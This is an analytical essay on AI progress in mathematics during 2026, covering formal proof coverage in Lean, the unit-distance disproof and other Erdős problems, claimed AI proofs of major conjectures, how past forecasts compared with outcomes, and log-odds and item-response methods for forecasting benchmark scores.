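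The last column assumes that Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, based on Jay's statement that the original Riemann proof was seven times the size of Mathlib. The 76,000 figure excludes comments and blank lines. The compact version has 113,000 lines with them included, so the proof shrank by a factor of about 150 when both versions are counted the same way. Sernau's team also released a more readable version with about 300,000 lines of code.

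Lines of code are evidently a bad measure of how much mathematics Mathlib lacks. The compact version of the whole proof, including its tools, is about 3% as long as Mathlib, although the original proof's length suggested that the Riemann hypothesis needed several times as much theory as Mathlib contains. The compact version was written to be short, so ordinary library code for the same theory would be longer, but probably far fewer than 17 million lines.

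A short proof in Lean can still be hard to understand. By November 22 Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the original with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduced the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but did not prove any of them outright, so readers still depended on the Lean code for that part.

### Does coverage predict the order?

The order in which AI produced results across subfields partly matches how well Lean covers them. The earliest AI solutions to Erdős problems were in number theory and combinatorics, where many questions are easy to state in Lean. Topology's landmark result came last, and some well-known topology was still missing from Lean in 2026. In an August talk, Rothgang listed Perelman's theorem, which settles the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as still being formalized.

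In other subfields, progress doesn't match coverage well. AI constructed a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere by August, two months before its first landmark in number theory. As late as November, just stating the Hodge conjecture, which is also about spaces described with complex numbers, took over 10,000 extra lines of formal code. This comparison is rough because one conjecture can't represent all of geometry, but if coverage had a strong effect, the number theory landmark should have come first.

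In several cases, AI found the proof before anyone had a Lean version. OpenAI announced its unit-distance result in May as a proof in ordinary language, and a Lean version existed by August. For the local smoothing conjecture in October, the Lean version followed one day later. Gaps in Mathlib can't have prevented these discoveries, though they may have delayed confirmation. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence against the idea that Mathlib's coverage explains why progress differs between subfields, because its proof was released in Lean even though Mathlib lacked most of the tools it needed.

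The December result on exotic spheres is harder to interpret. Progress in topology came late, as thin coverage would predict, but the OpenAI model proved the main result in Lean despite the remaining gaps. Perhaps thin coverage had held topology back until models could build the missing theory themselves. Or perhaps coverage never mattered much, and nobody had given a strong enough model the right problem. The code could help decide between these explanations. If the proof relies on large libraries that AI had built that autumn, better coverage probably helped. If the model built most of the theory itself, the lack of coverage added work that the model could already handle.

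Coverage probably had more influence on which problems people gave to AI. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, attempted only Erdős problems that already had a Lean statement, so it could succeed only in subjects where someone had written such statements.

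## Known techniques, earlier human effort and the choice of problems

AI can produce early results in a subfield even if it is no better at that kind of mathematics than at any other. The subfield may have open problems that existing methods can solve once somebody combines them, it may have many problems that hardly anyone has tried, or people may have given AI more of its problems. If a model is really better at one subfield than another, it should still do better there when the problems from both are alike in all three respects and it has the same budget for each. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the evidence comes from individual results and from what happened when companies tried a wider range of problems.

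### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance that occurs often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit. If the squared distance is 5, a point in the middle of the grid has eight neighbors at that distance, each two steps away in one direction and one step in the other. A squared distance of 5 × 13 gives 16 neighbors, and 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. Each additional prime that is one more than a multiple of four doubles the number of neighbors, but it also increases the distance, so the grid has to be larger.

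This gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant *C*. The term $C/\log\log n$ approaches zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$. Morrison explains in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that people believed the conjecture partly because a 2025 paper had proved a similar limit for most other ways of measuring distance.

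In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements of *n* points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs of points at distance 1, for a fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large *n*. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the proof. It starts from Erdős's grid, with each point (*a*, *b*) written as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). For each ordinary prime that factors this way, one can choose either factor, and each such choice doubles the number of neighbors.

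Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, called number fields. In a suitable field, a single prime such as 101 splits into many factors, and each pair of factors adds another choice.

The numbers in such a field form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and keeping only one coordinate of each point flattens this grid into the plane. The fields are chosen so that many pairs of points end up exactly one unit apart. As the number of dimensions rises, the number of points and the number of neighbors per point both grow exponentially, which raises the exponent by a fixed amount. In most series of fields, the grid would also become sparser and cancel this gain, but a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite series that avoids this problem.

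In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). With that exponent, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of unit-distance pairs by about 2.02 instead of 2.

### Why experts had missed it

Nearly all the tools were already in the literature. Number theorists knew of series of fields with even stronger properties than the model's proof required, and others had used such series to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Alon and colleagues identify the growing number field as a new ingredient. A Lean version described in *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes two published theorems and is only 14,831 lines long, compared with 1.2 million for the version mentioned earlier. The difference suggests,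 though only roughly, that most of the proof consists of mathematics that was already known.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Bloom writes that to find the construction, a good mathematician would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to complete it.

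Sawin explains that the third condition was so unlikely because any single number field, however large, gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of fields, but he kept their size bounded because letting it grow seemed "very scary" and often fails.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But they had no particular reason to look, whereas OpenAI was running the model on a collection of Erdős problems (OpenAI, 2026). Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, noticed that most of it was spent trying to disprove the conjecture.

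This kind of advantage should be largest in subfields where specialists rarely know the tools that would help, as in discrete geometry, at least for this problem. The advantage may not last, because people can reuse a connection once they know about it. According to Quanta Magazine, four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

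### Problems that few people had tried

Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure ones that needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183, on which mathematicians had published numerous papers and partial results.

Neglected problems can make a subfield look easy for AI when it isn't. Suppose one subfield has a list of 300 open problems, 100 of them neglected, and another has a list of 100, five of them neglected. In both, a model solves 30% of the neglected problems and 3% of the others, roughly the rates on the integer-sequence conjectures and Bloom's list of 68, respectively. It will solve 36 problems in the first subfield and about four in the second. The first subfield has eight times as many solutions and nearly three times the success rate,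 although the model is equally good at both.

Such a lead also shrinks as the neglected problems run out. Bloom hoped for something like this when he started the site, with modern methods clearing up the obscure questions and leaving a core of hard ones.

To correct for neglect, one can compare only problems that specialists have worked on for years. AI's record in combinatorics then looks less dominant but still substantial. For example, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962 and is number 548 on the site. The conjecture states that a network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every tree on *k* points. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases.

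The proof is short. It sums, over every possible order of the *n* points, the number of points linked to the first. If the network has *m* links, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. By induction, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if some tree on *k* points is missing. Combining the two gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2 in that case, so a network with more links contains every tree on *k* points. The result can't be attributed to neglect of the problem or to a tool from a distant field.

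### Who chooses the problems

Erdős's questions were scattered across more than 1,000 papers until Bloom collected them. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that AI companies realized the collection "could effectively be a benchmark". Most of its problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, so those subjects got attention early.

Subjects without lists of problems get fewer attempts. In May, Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic and arithmetic geometry at the University of Toronto, observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through entire problem lists and solving some of the problems. He wrote that many people in his own area work on "*programs*, rather than *problems*", meaning they spend a long time trying to understand a subject instead of trying to settle one statement. He said AI had had minimal impact there, but he didn't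 expect that to last.

Companies also choose problems that suit their staff. Anthropic employed the number theorist Levent Alpöge. *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier and Rafi, 2026) mentions that Anthropic published Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before Alpöge released the proof. The proof might have come later if Anthropic had hired a topologist instead.

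If the choice of problems explained much of the early pattern, a broader set should have spread the results across more subfields. That happened in October, when OpenAI released results from about 4,000 problems and only a fifth of them were in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the model was also new. A clean test would be to run an older model on the broader set, or the new model on the older list.

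### Litt's comparison of subfields

In January 2026 Litt told Epoch AI that models were stronger in optimization than in algebraic geometry and number theory, where they were "just not that good". He gave several reasons:

- **Staff expertise.** Litt's impression was that OpenAI had experts in optimization who had generated a lot of data and used their knowledge to guide the models.
- **Training data.** He guessed that problems about inequalities were easier to generate and more plentiful than problems in algebraic geometry.
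- **Code.** Someone looking for a counterexample to an inequality can write a program to test cases. For many questions about curved shapes in algebraic geometry, there is probably no useful program to write.

Litt also saw models work differently in combinatorics and algebraic geometry. Given a combinatorics question, a model would make a real attempt to solve it. Given a statement in algebraic geometry, it would look for something close in the literature and add one or two steps of reasoning. A graduate student with the same knowledge would get much further. Litt said this was "just based on vibes". He was skeptical of another explanation, that models lack visual intuition, since some geometers can't form mental images either.

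This ranking was out of date for number theory by the autumn, because AI had by then produced OpenAI's October theorem on the zeta function and the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. In algebraic geometry, OpenAI published partial results on the Hodge conjecture, but they aren't enough to tell whether the subject has caught up.

The reversal doesn't show that Litt was wrong about January's models. It may support his point about expertise, because the companies had number theorists by then. Alpöge was at Anthropic, and in July Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal. Expertise is unlikely to be the only explanation, though, since OpenAI's results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Whether code helps with a problem seems to matter less than it did, as both zeta-function results are general proofs.

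Litt had also cautioned against reading too much into the models' strengths, because there were only three or four good models and each was like a single mathematician with particular talents and gaps. If the gaps are accidents of how a company trained one model, the next model may have different ones. A difference between subfields that disappears within a year is more likely to come from such an accident than from a permanent limit of AI.

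### Recombination or new ideas

If AI could only recombine known ideas, it should stall in subfields that need new ones. In the summer of 2026, several experts thought AI was limited in this way. Schneier and Rafi divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and wrote that none had required an extensive new theory. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works at the intersection of combinatorics, probability and computer science, stresses in *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) that models have taken in the entire past literature, which no human can do. She expects AI to dominate problem-solving for about 20 years in a big "mop up", but doubts that it will ever supply the key ideas needed after that.

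Others had already seen new ideas in AI proofs. Writing about the unit distance proof, Shankar said that models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People had approached the problem through probability for 60 years, but the model found a different proof that took less than a page.

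The strongest testimony for new ideas concerns the Unique Games proof of October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a value so that checking a few positions can detect errors. Moshkovitz said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction, and that the code was neither of two she named for comparison.

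She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining how that work could get around known impossibility results. Her judgment could change as people understand the proof better, but she is well placed to recognize a familiar method in this subject. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists were rushing to publish their own milestone on the conjecture when rumors of the AI proof spread in September, so neglect isn't a plausible explanation either.

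The October release contains both kinds of result even within theoretical computer science, so a whole subfield can't be classified as needing new ideas or not. Aaronson says the faster matrix multiplication uses a completely different approach from earlier records. He also lists a result about small quantum circuits that many of his colleagues had been closing in on.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new idea. Litt sees a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, since a new technique arguably combines "100 different things". The claim that AI only recombines ideas is hard to refute if any new technique can be called a combination after the fact. The Unique Games proof is good evidence against the narrower claim that AI only applies methods specialists would recognize.

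### Subfields that advance by building theory

In some subfields, mathematicians make progress mainly by inventing definitions and working out what follows from them. AI might be slow there because this is a different kind of work, or only because the arguments are longer.

Gowers's research group at Cambridge has a measure of a proof's difficulty based on the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* yes-or-no answers to specify and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2*ᵏ* + *t*, because anyone without the hints can try every combination. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs few hints, starting with "look for a counterexample". He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need many more, because it involved several surprising ideas.

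On this view, building a theory is an extreme case of a proof that needs many hints, so it differs from other proofs only in length. It could still look like a different kind of task, because a system that mainly tries possibilities would fail on nearly all long proofs.

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence that length alone is no longer such a barrier, because they completed a very long argument in a subject known for its theory. Litt had said in January that a proof would presumably involve "various objects and theories that don't yet exist". Tao's first impression was that the proof drew on the full power of existing theory. Perhaps the problem needed less new theory than Litt expected, or perhaps the new theory is somewhere in the code and few people have understood it yet.

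But proving a stated theorem, however long the proof, is only part of this work. Litt describes how mathematicians "make friends with" a new object by playing with examples until they develop intuitions about it. He thought January's models could not do this, and that a company would have to train a new model before it could really learn an unfamiliar theory. He was waiting for signs of progress such as an interesting new definition, a conjecture about a new phenomenon, or a new technique. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games code suggests that AI has produced at least a new technique.

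The other two are harder to judge. In May, Bloom told Physics World that as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics. François Charton of Axiom Math said that theory building was "completely out of reach". Neither statement shows whether AI is incapable of this work or has had little chance to try it, because a subject with few lists of precise questions gives AI little to attempt. Success would also take longer to recognize. A proof is either right or wrong, but the value of a new framework becomes clear only when other mathematicians adopt it, which can take years.

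## How forecasts of AI mathematics compared with what happened

Charton's remark that theory building was out of reach included no date, so it is hard to score. But since late 2024, mathematicians, AI researchers and bettors have made many forecasts specific enough to compare with events. Most underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and reached the same conclusion about AI in general.

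The table includes some predictions that were too fast or about right, because a list of only failed predictions would prove little. Several rows come from prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. "FrontierMath" here means the benchmark without Tier 4.

| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Richard Borcherds | AI overtakes people at research in about ten years | Not yet | Open |
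| Late 2024 | Terence Tao | AI very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years | By October 2026, AI was proving open conjectures from a single prompt | Too slow for proofs, open for the rest of research |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems around 2054 (median) | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 (median) | 40.7% | Accurate |
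| February 2025 | 15 users of a forecasting site | 65.7% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Too fast |
| February 2025 | Prediction market | 59% chance of at least 50% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40.7% | Too fast |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt | About a 25% chance of autonomous top-journal papers by 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 | Too slow |
| July 2025 | Daniel Litt | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis not clearly on the horizon | November 2026, with a mathematician guiding | Too slow |
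| August 2025 | Benjamin Todd | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| October 2025 | Prediction market | 57% chance of under 35% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40.7% | Too slow |
| October 2025 | Prediction market | 10–20% on Tier 4 the likeliest result for 2025 | 18.8% | Accurate |
| January 2026 | Daniel Litt | AI solves no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Too slow |
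| January 2026 | Daniel Litt | 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | November 2026 | Too slow |
| May 2026 | Prediction market | 4% chance of at least 90% on Tier 4 in 2026 | 97.6%, then 100%, in September | Too slow |

### Mathematicians on automation and famous problems

Around the time FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI interviewed Tao, Gowers, Borcherds and the olympiad expert Evan Chen. All four thought that AI could in principle automate most mathematical research. Gowers gave no date. Borcherds estimated about ten years, but was sure only that it would take more than a year and almost certainly less than a century. He recalled strong chess players who had wrongly expected computers to stop improving.

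Whether Tao's forecast was right depends on what counts as research. If research means proving conjectures that someone else has stated, AI was doing it about two years later. If it includes choosing the questions and building theories, Tao could still be right. He also expected that within around five years mathematicians would explain proofs to a computer that would help formalize them. Less than two years later, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

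Litt's forecasts are easier to score. Willison (2025) quotes him asking, just after the 2025 olympiad, whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answering "Obviously not." In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that he expected people and AI together to solve at most one Millennium problem in the next ten years, and AI to solve none autonomously. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Litt had thought a solution to this problem was plausible, but he had in mind an effort that used more traditional deep learning instead of language models.

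His 15% for the Riemann hypothesis covered a proof by anyone. He based it on the chance that mathematicians would find a way to adapt André Weil's proof of a similar statement about curves. A proof of the hypothesis came within the first ten months. Spread evenly over ten years, 15% leaves only a little over 1% for that period. One event can't show that the forecast was wrong, but such an early proof is evidence that 15% was too low.

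In mid-2026 Litt still held that the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture needed new ideas of a kind that models had shown no sign of producing (Bain Capital Ventures, *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*). The Hodge conjecture remains open. By November, Aaronson had become wary of giving dates. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls a dinner at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

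### Litt's bet on research papers

In March 2025 Litt made a public bet with Tamay Besiroglu, one of FrontierMath's authors. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At those odds, Litt would profit on average only if Besiroglu's chance of winning was below 25%.

Besiroglu (2025) sets out the terms of the bet in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. AI had until March 2030 to show that it could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. It had to do so without detailed mathematical guidance and for at most $100,000 of computation per paper. One lucky success would not normally be enough, although Litt said that an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would be. Litt was the judge and intended to favor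 Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

In January 2026 Litt still put the chance at around 25% or a little higher, but a month later he expected to lose. In a statement excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged what existing models could do, leaving aside future ones.

May's unit-distance result met the standard of quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that Gowers would have accepted it for the *Annals* "without any hesitation". But it was a single result in discrete geometry, and the bet required a repeatable ability in number theory. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Litt called the result the only interesting one that AI had so far produced autonomously.

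Litt conceded in early August, after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results and more than three years before the deadline. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but predicted that it would very soon. OpenAI's October theorem on the zeta function probably meets the quality requirement, but it is not known whether it cost less than $100,000.

People betting on the same question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were closer than Litt at first. They put the chance at 63% in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026, although in that time AI solved its first open Erdős problems and Litt changed his mind.

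### Forecasts of FrontierMath scores

Forecasters first overestimated and later underestimated how far AI would progress in mathematics by the end of 2025. Around the start of that year, OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. In February 2025, users surveyed in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected 65.7% by December. Bettors on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%. By October, after progress had slowed, they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. Forecasters seem to have extrapolated from the most recent progress.

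A much larger group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey in which the median of 421 forecasts was within a point of the final score. Most respondents were fairly junior people working in AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Bettors on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* also picked the right range for December 2025 about two months ahead.

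The forecasts for 2026 were much too low. On February 23, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. It was still 4% on May 9, when the prices implied a median score of about 68%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and by mid-June Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of a score of at least 80% at 98.9%. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem on September 29.

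The 4% may still have been a reasonable estimate for the test as it stood in May, when faulty problems may have put 90% out of reach for any model. The market's rules also count scores on an updated version of comparable difficulty, so Epoch's corrections in June made a score above 90% much easier to reach. Bettors did not foresee the corrections or the models' progress.

The same correction makes Todd's forecast of 32% look further off than it was, because the 94% score comes from the repaired version. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50% on the old version in spring, so the forecast would have been too low even without the correction. Todd had not expected 97% until 2030.

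### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd made his forecast for a panel that answers monthly surveys about AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). His review compares forecasts by several groups across many subjects, including software and company revenue. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

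Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI researchers whose median forecast was 2054 had all published at leading conferences. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who made his forecast in July 2025, as one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

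Superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected faster progress than experts on at least one question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Asked in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

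Forecasts that overestimated the pace of AI progress are easier to find outside mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, five of which had reached their deadlines by September 2026. Four predicted faster progress than occurred, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, the only one about mathematics, correctly predicted a gold medal at the 2025 olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they show that company leaders' optimism was not generally a good guide.

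A milder example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which Todd thinks makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasts were wrong partly because forecasters drew straight lines through benchmark scores, which tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

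Forecasts for Tier 4 depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. The best model solved 3 of the 48 problems in July 2025 and 9 in December. If it kept gaining the same number of problems each month, its score would reach about 49% by December 2026. On an S-shaped curve, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by a constant factor over equal periods. That ratio rose about 3.5-fold, from 3:45 to 9:39, and twelve more months at the same pace would bring it to about 4.5 to 1, a score of 82%. The market's median in February was about 64%, between the two.

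Even the curve predicted slower progress than occurred, partly because of the corrected problems and perhaps because the models were improving faster. Such a curve can also predict progress that is too fast. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, were on the steep part of one, but the median forecast of 88% was higher than the result of 80.9%.

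Many people also thought AI would take years to get from olympiad problems to research. Litt pointed out in 2025 that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In January he added that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, and that he expected AI to produce high-quality mathematics at about the same time as it could complete software projects of that length. But if a company tries thousands of problems, AI can produce a famous theorem without being reliable at long tasks.

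Litt told Be Giant that he had expected models to work more like people. They acquired some missing abilities more easily than he had expected, and made up for others with their enormous knowledge. The models did lack some abilities, as Astra's low score on Bloom's list shows, but it was a mistake to think this would delay landmark results for many years.

Some forecasters judged AI by the models they could use themselves. One commenter on Besiroglu's market put the chance of *Annals*-quality papers in single digits because public models constantly made serious mistakes in research. Companies had stronger models by then, as the first round of First Proof showed. In May, an unreleased model produced the unit-distance result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* notes that this made Litt's description of AI as roughly at contest level obsolete after four months. Relying on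 public models can explain errors of months or perhaps a year, but not a median forecast of 2054.

Some forecasters probably also erred by relying too much on their own subfields. Litt based his forecasts for the famous problems mostly on his own areas, where he found January's models weak because their ideas on open problems were almost always nonsense. This can't be the main cause of the errors overall, because most of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey had no mathematical subfield to rely on, and their median forecast was still decades too late.

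## How to estimate when a subfield will be reached

The method depends on what "reached" means. To predict when AI will pass a subfield's exams or solve most of a fixed list of problems, one can follow its scores over time. A publishable result or a landmark takes only one success, so its date depends heavily on which problems people try and how often. These dates can be far apart. At the pace models improved on FrontierMath Tier 4 before June 2026, they would take about 19 months to go from solving 1% of a list to solving half of it.

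### Following a score over time

Because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, a common method is to draw a straight line through the log-odds instead of the percentages. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the method assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every month:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+bt$$

Here *t* is the number of months since the first score, *a* is the log-odds at that point and *b* is the monthly gain.

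In July 2025 the best model solved 3 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, so its log-odds were ln(3/45), or −2.71. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in spring 2026, for log-odds of ln(18/30), or −0.51. If that score dates from April, the log-odds rose by 2.20 in nine months, and *b* is about 0.24. The line then reaches 50% (log-odds of 0) in June 2026, 11 months after July 2025, and 90% (log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20) in March 2027, after 20 months.

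The table compares this line with the leading scores that were not used to draw it. The last column allows for faulty problems, as explained below.

| Month | Actual score | Log-odds line | Line allowing for faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| December 2025 | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| January 2026 | 31% | 22% | 24% |
| May 2026 | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| June 2026 (version 2) | 88% | 49% | 73% |
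| September 2026 (version 2) | 98% | 67% | 87% |

The line fits scores on the old version of the test fairly well, but is far off in June. It reaches 90% in March 2027, but GPT-6 Astra passed that score six months earlier.

Much of the miss comes from the change of version, because Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 faulty problems in June. One can allow for this by multiplying the curve by a ceiling *c*, the highest score that a perfect model could get:

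$$p=\frac{c}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

In the extreme case where no correct solution to a faulty problem could score, *c* was 0.62 on the old version and 1 on the new one. Refitting the same two scores with these values gives 73% for June, which closes about 60% of the gap, and reaches 90% in October 2026. The corrections probably explain somewhat less than 60% of the gap, since this is the extreme case.

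Models also seem to have improved faster than the line projected, which would explain the rest of the miss. Claude Fable 5's score in June was about three months ahead of the refitted line. Astra's was about six months ahead, but that figure is very uncertain because a single problem near the top of a test can change the estimated date by more than two months. Astra missed one of 41 problems, and if it had missed two, it would have been less than four months ahead.

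A forecaster in April could have seen that the estimate was shaky. GPT-5.4 Pro was already in use in March, and dating its score to March instead of April brings the 90% date forward from March 2027 to around the start of 2027. Chance matters more, because with so few problems *b* could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.10 to 0.39, which puts 90% between November 2026 and the middle of 2028. This calculation treats the two scores as independent samples, but both come from the same test, so the true range is somewhat narrower. Astra's September score came before even the earliest date in that range.

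### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

A line through one test can't use scores from other tests. Item response models, which come from educational testing, get around this by giving every model an ability and every problem a difficulty on the same scale. The chance that a model solves a problem is

$$P(\text{solve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta-d)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the problem's difficulty and *s* is the steepness, or how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When *θ* equals *d*, the chance is 50%.

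The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about release dates or computing power. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ability gain needed to raise a benchmark score depends heavily on the benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

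If ability rises steadily, this formula produces the straight line in log-odds, with *b* equal to *s* times the monthly gain in ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of the index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Although the fit used no dates, the ability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time. That supports using a log-odds line for a single test, but not applying its slope to another test. A list whose problems vary widely in difficulty has a low *s*, so its score rises more slowly for the same gain in ability.

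To forecast a subfield, one can add a term *u* for how much better or worse a model is there than in general:

$$P(\text{solve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta+u-d)}}$$

If *u* stays constant while ability rises by *g* points a month, a weakness in a subfield delays progress there by |*u*|/*g* months. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and 170 on its mathematics index. The best overall score rose by about 1.2 points a month in the 13 months between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and Astra's. At that rate, the four-point difference between Astra's two scores is worth about three months.

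But *u* doesn't always stay constant. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that most earlier Claude models did worse in mathematics than their overall index would suggest, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of it. Within six months of its publication, Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A modest weakness on benchmarks is evidently a poor guide to who will solve a particular famous problem.

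Nobody has an index for topology or algebraic geometry, and Epoch's method would not show whether AI is improving faster in one than in the other, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns, all the domain indexes are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Adding the same number to *u* for every model and to *d* for every problem in a subfield also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so scores alone can't show whether models are bad at topology or the topology problems are simply harder. Forecasters can ignore this because the date depends only on the difference between *u* and *d*, but explaining why subfields differ requires an outside measure of difficulty, such as how well specialists do on the same problems.

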